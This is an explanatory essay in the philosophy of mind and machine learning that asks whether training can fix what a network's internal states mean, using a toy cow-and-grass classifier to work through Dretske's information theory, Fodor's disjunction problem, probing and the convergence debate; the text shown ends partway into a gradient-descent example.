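# Whether Training Can Fix the Meaning of a Learned System's Internal States

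## Internal states, meaning and training

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a score, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Its rules come from a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs come close to the ones its builders want. People who study trained networks often describe their internal states as having meaning. They say, for example, that one unit stands for cows, or that a pattern of activity stands for the position of a piece on a board. These descriptions may be only a convenient way of speaking, as when a sailor calls the sea angry, or they may be literally true, as when we say that a person looking at a cow is thinking about it. Long before neural networks became useful, philosophers asked how a brain state could be about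 anything, and several answered that learning or natural selection is responsible. Networks are a good place to test that answer because their builders can record their whole learning history.

### How a network learns

A unit's activation is the number it holds at a given moment. Units pass their activations to the next layer along connections, and each connection multiplies the activation by a number called its weight. The receiving unit adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) gives beginners an imaginary animal classifier whose hidden units have names such as "Paw" and "Fur", then warns them not to trust the picture. Real networks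 find patterns "that humans subsequently perceive as features" and name.

The running example is a still smaller classifier. Its builders have 1,000 training images, of which 500 show a cow on grass and 500 show neither a cow nor grass (for example, kitchens and parked cars). The network has two detector units. Unit C has activation 1 when the image contains a cow-shaped outline, and unit G has activation 1 when it contains grass; otherwise, each has activation 0. Both feed a single output unit, whose state is S. The target is the value the builders want S to take for a given image, which is 1 if a person has labelled the image "cow" and 0 if not.

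| Image | Number in training | C | G | Target for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither cow nor grass | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Empty meadow | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

Training works on the loss, a number that grows with the gap between output and target. A common choice is half the squared difference, ½(s − t)², where s is the value of S and t is the target. The usual way to reduce it is gradient descent. In the review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs. For each knob, the procedure computes how much the loss would rise or fall if the knob turned by a tiny amount, and then it turns every knob a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

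new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

Suppose that the weights from C and G both start at 0.2, that the bias stays at 0, and that the first image shows a cow on grass. Then s = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the target is 1, and the loss is 0.18. The slope for the weight from C is −0.6, which is (s − t) times the activation of C. With a step size of 0.1, that weight rises to 0.26, and so does the weight from G, because G was just as active as C. On the same image, s is now 0.52 and the loss is about 0.115. An image of a kitchen changes neither weight, since both detectors are at 0. Further steps bring the sum of the two weights towards 1, and when it reaches 1 the loss is zero on all 1,000 images.

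Real training works on a larger scale than the cow classifier's. It averages the slopes over small batches of images, and in 2015 LeCun and colleagues were already describing systems with hundreds of millions of weights. It also differs in substance, because it carries the slopes backwards through the layers and so changes the weights leading into the hidden units. The detectors themselves are therefore products of training. In the cow classifier, C and G respond as described from the start, and training changes only the two weights into S.

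### Content and error

The content of a state is what it is about, or what it represents as being the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of two thoughts with different contents, the thought that blossoms are forming and the thought that the sun is shining. A theory of content tries to explain what gives each thought its content. The entry also points out that a belief can't be the belief that today is sunny unless it would be false on days that aren't sunny. Many philosophers therefore think a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent, meaning that it can occur when what it represents is not the case.

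"Correct" and "incorrect" are used here much as a biologist distinguishes a gland that works properly from one that does not. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, whether or not anyone thinks it ought to. The terms imply no moral judgment, and most of the theories at issue do not treat them as prescriptions.

If the trained cow classifier has a large weight from G, S will take a high value when the network is shown an empty meadow. That value misrepresents the meadow if S means that a cow is present, but it is accurate if S means that grass is present. For a cow on a beach, a low value of S would be wrong on the first reading and accurate on the second. The weights and activations are the same on both readings, so calling either output an error requires some further fact about S.

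The further fact might be how people label and interpret the output. The builders called it "cow", and the people who use the program read it that way. This gives S derived content, the kind a word on a road sign has, which depends on someone with thoughts of their own using or interpreting it that way. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, relies on this when he argues that deep learning models do represent their targets, since scientists take the numbers in the input and output layers to denote things in the world (a height in centimetres, points per game). But if the builders rename the output "pasture", its derived content changes while the weights stay the same. Convention also does much less to settle the content of the hidden units, which users need not interpret at all.

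The alternative is content that a state has without an interpreter, which philosophers call original or intrinsic. People's own thoughts seem to have it, since a belief about the weather is about the weather whether or not anyone interprets it, while rocks and lakes mean nothing by themselves. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), philosophers of cognitive science largely agree that such content requires a natural relation, causal or informational, between the internal state and the thing it is about. Because that relation is not enough alone, there must also be a history of selection or learning that gives the state a function, though some accounts of content make no use of history. A trained network plainly has a history of learning in some sense, but whether it is the right sort of history is much harder to settle.

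### Two uses of the word "representation"

Engineers and philosophers use the word "representation" for different things, which causes much confusion. To a machine-learning engineer, a representation is an internal encoding of the data that is useful for some operation or, more loosely, any pattern of activation between input and output. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes the most permissive definition, under which a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it statistically depends on. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents her excitement, and every layer of a network represents the input.

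This permissive usage lets engineers ask which encodings make a task easy to learn without first settling a dispute in the philosophy of mind. But it leaves no room for error. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches to the left for a cup that stands on the right, and the natural explanation is that her visual system has misrepresented where the cup is. Yet her visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone's, so nothing is wrong with them on a theory that counts only information. The usage also fails to give each state a single content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to an edge in the image also correlates with the boundary of an object and with a bit of texture, so on this usage it represents all three.

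The philosophical sense is more demanding, and people need it to explain a network's mistakes. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) imagines a language model that classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Harding points out that this explanation makes sense only if some state of the model can represent a word's part of speech and can misrepresent it. Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Roughly, an activation is incorrect when it causes the rest of the system to process an input as though the input had a property that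 it lacks.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third criterion, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain why a system succeeds or fails, so a test for whether something is a representation can do without it. That may be reasonable for a diagnostic test, but it does not resolve the meadow case. Anyone who claims that S means "cow" must still say whether a high S is an error when the image contains no cow, whatever criteria they use.

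The two senses of "representation" are easy to confuse. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, moves from one to the other. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that as models grow, the similarities they encode between inputs increasingly match, even when the models have different architectures or handle different kinds of data. They conclude that the models are converging on a representation of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren accept the word "representation" in the evidence, where it means an encoding, but object to the conclusion, because two systems can group inputs in the same way even if nothing has determined what their internal states are about.

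### Three questions about S

We can ask whether S represents anything, what it represents if it does, and how an observer could find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the first question, about status, from the second, about content, and remarks that the debate has tended to concentrate on content. A researcher might be convinced that S represents something, because the network relies on it, without knowing whether it represents cows or grass. The third question is about what a researcher can know, and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) has its best tools for answering this question.

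One such tool is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher fits to a network's activations to test whether they encode some property. On the 1,000 training images, a probe would find both "cow" and "grass" in S with perfect accuracy. It would do the same for C and G, because all three take the same values on those images. Pictures of beaches and empty meadows would distinguish C from G, but a probe would still show only what information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that a feature has become readable in a model's activations from the claim that the model's later computation uses it, and notes that probing alone cannot establish use.

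A researcher could intervene to test how much S depends on C, by forcing C to 0 while the network processes a cow on grass and measuring how far S falls. In a network this small, she could also read the weights and learn exactly what drives S and by how much. But she still wouldn't know whether a high S for an empty meadow is a false report of a cow. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem in neuroscience. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and mediates the snap at prey, but they still debate what the response represents.

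Researchers often deal with this problem by stating the system's task. If the task is to find cows, then the high S over the meadow is a mistake. Baker and colleagues consider this approach legitimate, but they add that when the task rests on the researcher's assumptions, the approach cannot settle a disagreement between two researchers who assume different tasks. Whether the high S is a mistake, and therefore what S means, then depends on an interpreter again. For S to mean "cow" independently of anyone's interpretation, something about the network or its past has to make finding cows its task.

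Training has to do two things, and the first is to fix content. Some facts about the 1,000 images, the loss and the changing weights would have to make S mean one thing rather than another, while still allowing S to be wrong. The same goes for C and G. Information alone cannot fix content in this way, because a state that means whatever reliably accompanies it is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The main proposals therefore also appeal to functions that a state acquires through learning or selection.

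The other task is to describe training without presupposing meaning. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) lists this among the accepted constraints on explanations of representation: they must allow for error, assign determinate contents, and avoid the circularity of using semantic terms to explain how a physical system comes to represent. Ordinary descriptions of training constantly break that last rule. A diagram in the review by LeCun and colleagues includes the words "compare outputs with correct answer", but the formula beside them contains only the difference between two numbers. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related objection to theories that base content on selection, arguing that their explanations of how content first arose already assume a system organised to use it. For the cow classifier, a person looked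 at 500 pictures, thought "cow", and typed a label that became a 1. If her thought is what makes 1 the right value for those pictures, then S gets its meaning from her. An account that needs no interpreter must find something else in the training that makes 1 right.

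## Why carrying information is not enough for meaning

The simplest natural relation between S and cows is correlation, since after training S goes up when there is a cow in the picture. The American philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of meaning on relations of this kind in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He needed a kind of information that exists whether or not anyone interprets it, because he wanted to use it to explain where interpreters come from. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it by a probability:

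r carries the information that s is F when P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

In this formula, s is a source, such as a fuel tank, and r is a signal, such as the reading on a gauge. The letter k stands for what the receiver already knows about the source. A reading carries the information that some fuel is left if the reading makes this certain and it wasn't certain already. The cow classifier knows nothing, so k can instead stand for the background condition that the image is one of the 1,000 training images.

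After training, S is 1 on the 500 images of cows on grass and 0 on the other 500. The probability of a cow is 0.5 given k alone and 1 given k and S = 1, so S = 1 carries the information that there is a cow. The calculation gives the same result for "grass", "cow and grass" and "cow or grass", because all four conditions hold in exactly the same 500 training images.

Dretske has three reasons for demanding a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that s is both. Information could also be lost in copying. If each of two links in a chain has a reliability of 0.91, the reliability of the whole chain can fall to about 0.83, and a network's layers form such a chain. Finally, Dretske wants information to be good enough for knowledge, and someone who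 draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes considers the demand a mistake, though not one that is fatal to the general plan.

### Measuring the amount

Engineers usually measure information with a quantity from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. The mutual information between S and a condition X is

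I(S; X) = Σ p(s, x) log₂ [ p(s, x) / (p(s) p(x)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of a value of S and a value of X. The fraction compares how often the two values occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If they are independent, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0.

For S and "cow" on the training images, only two combinations occur, each with probability 0.5. Each contributes 0.5 × log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = 0.5 bits, so the total is 1 bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. "Grass", "cow and grass" and "cow or grass" are true of exactly the same images as "cow" among the 1,000, so S carries exactly 1 bit about each of them too. Dretske warned against expecting more from Shannon's theory, which deals in average amounts of information. Two messages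 can carry equal amounts even if one is about a grandmother's stroke and the other is about a daughter's wedding.

Unlike the formula, Dretske's definition excludes accidental coincidences, because it requires the signal to depend lawfully on the condition. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both rooms are at 72°F, because it would still read 72°F if only the other room cooled. Suppose training had put all the weight on C, the cow-outline detector. S would then depend on cow outlines alone, and if cows and grass went together in the collection only by accident, S would carry information about cows and none about grass. But the two weights in the example started equal and rose together, so each ends at 0.5, and S reaches 1 only when both detectors are active. S therefore depends on both the cow and the grass, and the lawfulness requirement rules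 out neither.

### Fodor's disjunction problem

Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false. Dretske accepts this consequence, and remarks that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. If S = 1 carries the information that a cow is present, the probability of a cow given S = 1 is 1, so S cannot be 1 when there is no cow. Suppose someone shows the network a plywood cow in a field, C and G both respond, and S is 1. Once plywood cows are among the possibilities, S = 1 no longer carries the information that there is a cow. It carries at most the information that there is a cow or a plywood cow, which is true.

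Thoughts are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts Colleen's spots, which mean measles only if she has measles, with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which keeps its meaning when she is healthy. A belief is like the sentence in this respect. In 1984 the philosopher Jerry Fodor turned the difference into an objection to every theory that gets meaning from causes or correlations alone. The objection runs as follows:

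1. Suppose that a state means whatever causes it, or whatever it correlates with.
2. Cows cause high values of S, and so does an occasional horse at dusk.
3. We would like to say that S means "cow", and that the horse has caused an error.
4. But the horse is a cause of S as well, so by step 1 it has as good a claim as the cows to a place in the content. S therefore means "cow or horse".
5. A horse is a cow or a horse, so there was no error.

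The same treatment works on any mistake, whatever caused it, so under the theory there are no mistakes. The problem also arises without an "or". Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, point out that one could ask instead why a frog's state means "fly" rather than "dark object". The second content is harder to get wrong, because a pellet is a dark object too. They add that the same problem arises with contents that are too specific, such as "cow and grass".

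One reply is that only reliable causes should count, and horses cause S only now and then. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, answers that any cause is reliable if the circumstances are described in enough detail, since a horse of that shape in that light would cause a high S every time. Another reply counts only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as daylight and a clear view. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives two of Fodor's objections. If only cows cause S in good light, S might mean "cow in good light" instead of "cow". And even if S does mean "cow" in good light, something must explain why it keeps that meaning at dusk, when other things also cause it. Dretske responds by letting learning fix the content, and Fodor by asking which causal connections depend on which others.

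### What a probe measures

A probe's simple classifier is often a weighted sum followed by a threshold, and the researcher scores it on images she did not use to fit it. If H(X) is her uncertainty about the property before she looks at the activation, and L is the probe's average error in bits (its logarithmic loss), then the mutual information between activation and property is at least H(X) − L. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations carry at least this much information about the property, and that a simple function can extract it.

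The disjunction problem also arises on the training images, where probes for "cow" and "grass" both score perfectly. The two labels match on every image, and both probes are fitted to the same activations, so a deterministic fitting procedure produces the same function for both.

More varied images help, but they don't remove the difficulty. Suppose the trained network, with both weights at 0.5, receives 1,000 new images: 400 cows on grass, 400 with neither cow nor grass, 100 cows on sand and 100 empty meadows. S is 1 for the cows on grass, 0.5 for the cows on sand and the empty meadows, and 0 for the rest.

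| Candidate content | Images where it holds | Best accuracy of a probe on S | Mutual information with S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 500 | 90% | 0.80 bits |
| Grass | 500 | 90% | 0.80 bits |
| Cow and grass | 400 | 100% | 0.97 bits |
| Cow or grass | 600 | 100% | 0.97 bits |

The 90% figure for "cow" is equally consistent with two explanations. S may mean "cow" and the network sometimes gets it wrong, or S may mean something else that goes with cows 90% of the time. When the probe misses, it disagrees with the researcher's label, but this doesn't show whether the network's state was in error. If she relied on the most accurate probe, she would have to choose between "cow and grass" and "cow or grass", which are probably the two contents people would be least likely to propose.

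### The debate over convergence

The same problem arises when researchers compare whole models. Landau and Keren base their objection to the Platonic representation hypothesis on the disjunction problem. To gather evidence for the hypothesis, researchers give two models the same inputs, make a table for each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and compare the tables. Matching tables don't determine which occurrences of a state are errors. For example, two cow classifiers, one relying only on C and the other only on G, would have identical tables on the 1,000 training images but opposite values of S for an empty meadow.

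Researchers also dispute how far models converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the usual similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Wider layers raise the score that some measures give by chance. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair, so the highest score found by chance also rises. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs between two models many times, recomputed the whole analysis after each shuffle, and counted only the similarity above a threshold set by the shuffled scores.

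Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced the correlation between the language model's capability and linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), a common measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But for a local measure, the number of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, it stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that as models improve, they become more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart inputs are. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation.

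Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think that the correction itself may have removed the global trend. The layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, and that level can grow faster across a family of models than the real score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when they instead corrected the scores at a fixed layer (the middle or the last one), so they regard global convergence as an open question. They also qualify Koepke and colleagues' separate finding that the overlap of neighbours collapses on much larger sets of inputs. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among a million inputs than among a thousand, so at least part of the collapse comes from applying a finer test.

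Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues in support, and describe their result as one about accidental correlations between activations and "target properties". This is not quite accurate, because Gröger and colleagues compared models with each other, and their scores don't involve any property of the world, such as the presence of a cow. Even if Shi and colleagues are right that global convergence is real, the models could agree perfectly while Fodor's question remained open for every one of their states.

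### Taking the strongest correlate

One way to repair the theory is to say that a state means only the thing it correlates with most strongly. Marius Usher proposed a statistical theory of this kind in 2001, and Chris Eliasmith proposed another in 2005. Such theories allow for error. Suppose that a different cow classifier sees 100 cows, 100 horses and 800 other things, and that its output is high for 95 of the cows, 5 of the horses and nothing else. The mutual information between the output and "cow" is about 0.40 bits, against 0.27 for "cow or horse". The output correlates more strongly with "cow", so its high values for the five horses are errors.

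Which correlate is strongest, however, depends on how we measure strength. If it is the condition most probable given the state, "cow" can never beat "cow or horse", since a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts. Mutual information avoids this problem in the horse case, but not for S. On the 1,000 varied images, "cow and grass" and "cow or grass" tie, and both share more information with S than "cow" or "grass" does alone. The number of the two things present (both, one or neither) shares even more, at 1.52 bits. That number is what the network computes, and if a state means whatever its mechanism computes, it can hardly ever be wrong.

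A related difficulty is that S may end up meaning something closer to it in the causal chain than the cow. The cow affects the light, the light determines the pixels, and the pixels activate C. Information about the cow can get lost at any step but can't increase, so S has at least as much mutual information with the pixels as with the cow. A theory that takes a state to mean whatever it correlates with most strongly therefore tends to make S mean a pattern in the image. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call this the distality problem. They tested eight basic theories that use only probabilities and causal relations, along with 240 combinations of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem or the distality problem, but none could handle both. The result doesn't apply to theories that add something else, such as a function or a history.

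### Settling for less than certainty

Perhaps the problem is the demand for certainty. Sober, Shapiro and Roche observe in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that if a belief has a certain content precisely when the two are positively correlated, the belief can be false. A positive correlation requires only that the condition be more probable given the state than it is overall. The probability of a cow is 0.5 among the 1,000 varied images and 0.83 among the 600 where S is above zero. On this view, S above zero means "cow", and it is false when the image shows an empty meadow.

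This is a fair answer to the objection that correlation leaves no room for error, but it doesn't single out one content for S. When S is above zero, the probability of "grass" also rises from 0.5 to 0.83, that of "cow and grass" from 0.4 to 0.67, and that of "cow or grass" from 0.6 to 1. These three are therefore positively correlated with S being above zero, as "cow" is. If all four are contents of S, then when S is above zero over the meadow, which has grass but no cow, "cow" and "cow and grass" are false while "grass" and "cow or grass" are true.

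Sober and colleagues go beyond the bare correlation by looking for circumstances in which natural selection would favour a belief in X over a belief in "X or Y". Roche and Sober work out such a case with two imaginary frogs. The first has one belief, "fly or pellet", which is never false, and eats whatever triggers that belief. The second has separate beliefs about flies and pellets and sometimes confuses them. If pellets are common and harmful enough, the second frog does better despite its mistakes, because it avoids most of the pellets. Roche and Sober also use Hirotugu Akaike's standard statistical criterion, which weighs a model's fit to the data against its number of adjustable parameters. By that criterion, a simple hypothesis that attributes some false beliefs to an animal can be expected to predict better than a complicated one that attributes none.

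Both arguments presuppose that the animals have beliefs. Roche and Sober say that they are asking what counts as evidence that a state has a certain content, and that they leave aside what gives it that content. A researcher who already had reason to think that S means something could use their method to choose between "cow" and "cow or grass", but something other than the method would have to make her choice right.

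### Errors that happen every time

The errors about horses at dusk are occasional. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that a theory of content should also allow for a state that is wrong in the same way nearly every time, and that this is much harder to do. Her main example is colour. Some philosophers hold that physical objects don't have the colours we see them as having. If they are right, our experience of a tomato as red is false in the same way every time. Such an experience could still be useful, since a driver can find her car by looking for the red one, provided it looks the same every time. Mendelovici argues here only that a theory of content shouldn't rule out this possibility in advance, not that colour experience is actually like this.

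The strongest-correlate theory rules out error, or nearly rules it out, because it allows a state to be wrong only if it isn't wrong too often. Suppose the classifier that confuses horses with cows gets worse, so that its output is high for all 100 cows and all 100 horses. The output now has 0.72 bits of mutual information with "cow or horse" and only 0.27 with "cow". On this theory, its content has therefore changed from "cow" to "cow or horse", and the high outputs for horses no longer count as mistakes.

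Mendelovici extends the objection to theories that fix content in some favoured set of conditions, such as those in which a state helped an animal's ancestors to survive. On these theories, a state's content is whatever it responds to in those conditions, so it can't be wrong in them. Suppose that all 500 animals in the cow pictures were really bison, and the labeller did not notice. If what S tracked in the training images fixes its meaning, S represents bison and is right about every bison it meets. This is odd, because we would like to say that the network learned to mistake bison for cows. But that description may get its appeal from the word "cow" that the labeller typed, and so from derived content. This makes the objection less damaging for a classifier than for colour experience.

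## Dretske's account of learning, applied to gradient descent

Dretske always held that learning turns the information a state carries into meaning, and that a state does not mean everything it carries information about. He developed this view in 1981, 1986 and 1988, giving learning a somewhat different role each time.

### Lessons about birds

In the 1981 version, a state gets its content while a learner is acquiring a concept. Dretske compares this to a map, where a patch of blue ink means there is water at a certain place because mapmakers gave blue ink the function of carrying that information. If a careless mapmaker puts a blue patch in the middle of a desert, it still means water, and the map is wrong. Dretske thinks learning has the same effect on brain states, although nobody assigns them functions. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and gives her feedback until some structure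 in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. From then on, each occurrence of that structure represents something as a bird. If the child sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has occurred without the information it developed to carry, and she has a false belief.

Philosophers use "learning period" for the time in which lessons fix the content of an internal state. The idea suits networks better than children in one respect, because a network's builders stop changing its weights at a definite step, while no one can name the day on which a child finished learning what a bird is. The builders also know how the learning works, whereas Dretske wrote that a child's success in telling birds from other animals is "as far as I am concerned, a miracle".

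On this account, much of learning consists of discarding information. Someone who glances round a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without counting them or coming to believe that there are 28. Her experience carries the number in the way a photograph would, along with a great deal else. Recognising an apple as an apple means extracting one piece of information from such a mixture and dropping the rest. Similarly, the pixels given to the cow classifier carry information about the cow's colour, its position and the weather, none of which reaches S. But information about the cow and information about the grass both reach S, so the loss of information doesn't determine which of the two S means.

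Dretske considered a similar problem. All water contains oxygen, so when a child learns what water is from samples of it, oxygen is always present too. Dretske had to explain why the internal structure she develops doesn't mean "oxygen". He answers that we can test her on rust and air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. If she doesn't respond to them, she hasn't become sensitive to oxygen. The structure's content depends on the properties that actually cause her response, and those carry the information that something is water, or information close to that. We can test the classifier in the same way by showing it a cow on sand and an empty meadow. With both weights at 0.5, S doesn't reach 1 for either. By Dretske's test, S = 1 has come to mean something like "cow on grass", so it isn't an error when S stays below 1 for a cow on a beach.

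The test also creates a problem in the aeroplane case. If the child's failure to respond to rust shows that her structure doesn't mean "oxygen", her response to the aeroplane ought to show that it means "bird or aeroplane". Dretske needs a reason to count the failure as evidence about content but the response to the aeroplane as an error, and Fodor uses this gap in his attack on the learning period.

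### Bacteria with magnets

In his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, Dretske turned to functions to explain how a state can misrepresent. A thing can fail to perform its function, so a state whose function is to indicate some condition can occur when the condition is absent, and it then misrepresents. Indicating a condition means carrying the information that it obtains, as in Dretske's 1981 definition, but with fixed background conditions, such as intact wiring, in place of the receiver's knowledge, k. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a theory of where content comes from can't start with a receiver who already knows things.

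Dretske tested the idea on ocean bacteria that need surroundings without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north and so direct them down into the sediment, where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water where the oxygen kills them. This is a natural case of misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen. But their function may be only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still did perfectly. The history of selection doesn't settle which function they have, because the magnets helped the bacteria find the sediment only by responding to the field.

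This is the distality problem again, with the magnetic field in place of the pixels. A solution has to allow that a person who sees a chair across the room represents the chair rather than the light coming from it, since otherwise she wouldn't walk over to sit down. Giving the bacteria a second way to detect the same object, such as light sensors, doesn't solve the problem, because their internal state could then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light", which is still a list of nearby conditions.

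Dretske's solution was to require learning. Suppose an animal recognises a predator by its shape, then learns its smell, then its footsteps, and could go on to learn any number of further signs of the same predator. The animal's state then has no fixed set of nearby stimuli to indicate, so Dretske concluded that its function is to indicate the predator. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. The learning requirement also seems to rule out misrepresentation in any perceptual system that an animal has from birth. By 1988 Dretske appears to have stopped requiring learning for every kind of content, though he kept the requirement for the kind that explains behaviour.

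A network with frozen weights fails the 1986 condition because the images that make S high form a fixed list. There are 256^10,000 possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, so the list is finite, though nobody could write it out. While training continues, the builders can add new routes to S, such as pictures from a heat-sensing camera. On this account, S might be about cows during training and stop being about them when the builders release the network, which is hard to believe. A defender could reply that open-ended training is enough, since content depends on history. But we would still need to know what makes the heat pictures a new route to the same thing. In training, only their shared target of 1 connects them with the old pictures.

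### Recruitment

The 1988 version, in *Explaining Behavior*, starts from a puzzle about reasons. Fred walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is one there. But he also does so because nerve signals make his muscles contract, and a complete account of those signals seems to leave his belief no role in causing the walk. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) sets out Dretske's solution, which depends on distinguishing two kinds of cause.

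They imagine a friend whose garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The triggering cause is the rising temperature, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat and closes a circuit. This explains why the door opened when it did, but not why the friend connected a thermostat to it. He may have found that opening the door cools the house, or he may have done it as a joke. His reason is the structuring cause, which explains why the system is wired so that one event leads to another.

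Dretske puts meaning among the structuring causes. His main example is a rat in a box with a light and a lever, where pressing the lever produces food only while the light is on:

1. Before training, some state of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on. It indicates the light, but it doesn't make the rat press anything.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives.
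3. The reward strengthens the connection between that brain state and the movement of the paw. Other states of the rat's brain don't gain control of the paw, because they don't go with the light.
4. The fact that the state indicates the light is therefore part of the explanation of why it now causes pressing.
5. By being recruited in this way, the state acquires the function of indicating the light. It now represents the light as being on, and it misrepresents if it ever occurs in the dark.

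The light triggers each press through nerve signals. The rat has this wiring rather than some other because of what the internal state indicates. Dretske calls such a state a belief, or at least a proto-belief. He labels the indicator C, the condition F and the movement M, but C already names a unit in the cow classifier, so this report uses the word "indicator" instead.

### Sea slugs, butterflies and Oedipus

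Lockery and Stich asked whether anything in a nervous system matches this scheme. Neurobiologists then knew little about operant conditioning, in which the reward depends on what the animal does, as it does for the rat. They knew more about classical conditioning, in which the reward or punishment follows a stimulus whatever the animal does. Lockery and Stich argued that the difference doesn't matter here, since in both cases learning strengthens one of many possible connections because its indicator is correlated with reinforcement.

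Their best evidence comes from the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Sensory neurons in the siphon, each responsive to touch in its own region, connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. Experimenters paired the activity of one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail. Afterwards that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal, while a neuron whose activity they had not paired with the shock did not. Later work located the change at the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. Training only strengthened a connection that already existed, but Dretske needs only that what a neuron indicates should explain why its connection was the one strengthened.

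Lockery and Stich consider the account a poor model of human thought. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry but didn't believe that his mother would be, although any state that indicated one of them indicated the other. Fred can believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes. They doubt that functions are specific enough to capture such fine distinctions, and they support this with one of Dretske's own examples. Monarch butterflies taste foul because of a substance in the plants they feed on, and viceroys look like monarchs but lack the substance. A bird that has eaten several foul-tasting monarchs learns to avoid both. The state that makes it avoid them indicates foul-tasting monarchs, monarchs in general, and monarchs or viceroys.

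Dretske's rule is that a state represents whichever condition explains its recruitment. Only foul-tasting butterflies punished the bird, so Lockery and Stich conclude that its state should represent only foul-tasting monarchs. By the same reasoning, if a rat gets food on only some of its presses while the light is on, its state should represent only the flashes that went with food. That leaves no explanation of why the rat presses at the other flashes, which look the same to it. If the state instead represents everything that triggers it, the rat and the bird never misrepresent anything, which is the disjunction problem again.

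### One step of gradient descent

The parts of Dretske's scheme all have counterparts in the cow classifier.

| Role | Rat | Cow classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Brain state that goes with the light | Unit G or unit C |
| Condition indicated | Light on | Grass or cow outline |
| Movement | Pressing the lever | High value of S |
| What changes the connection | Food | Gap between S and the target |
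| What grows | Connection to the paw | Weight into S |

We can follow the recruitment exactly if we change the output unit slightly. Let z be the weighted sum that reaches the output unit, including the bias, and let

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This function, the sigmoid, turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the sum is 0. Its usual loss is −log s when the target is 1 and −log(1 − s) when the target is 0. The slope for a weight is then (s − t) times the unit's activation, as before. The weights and bias start at 0, and each step uses the average slope over the 1,000 images.

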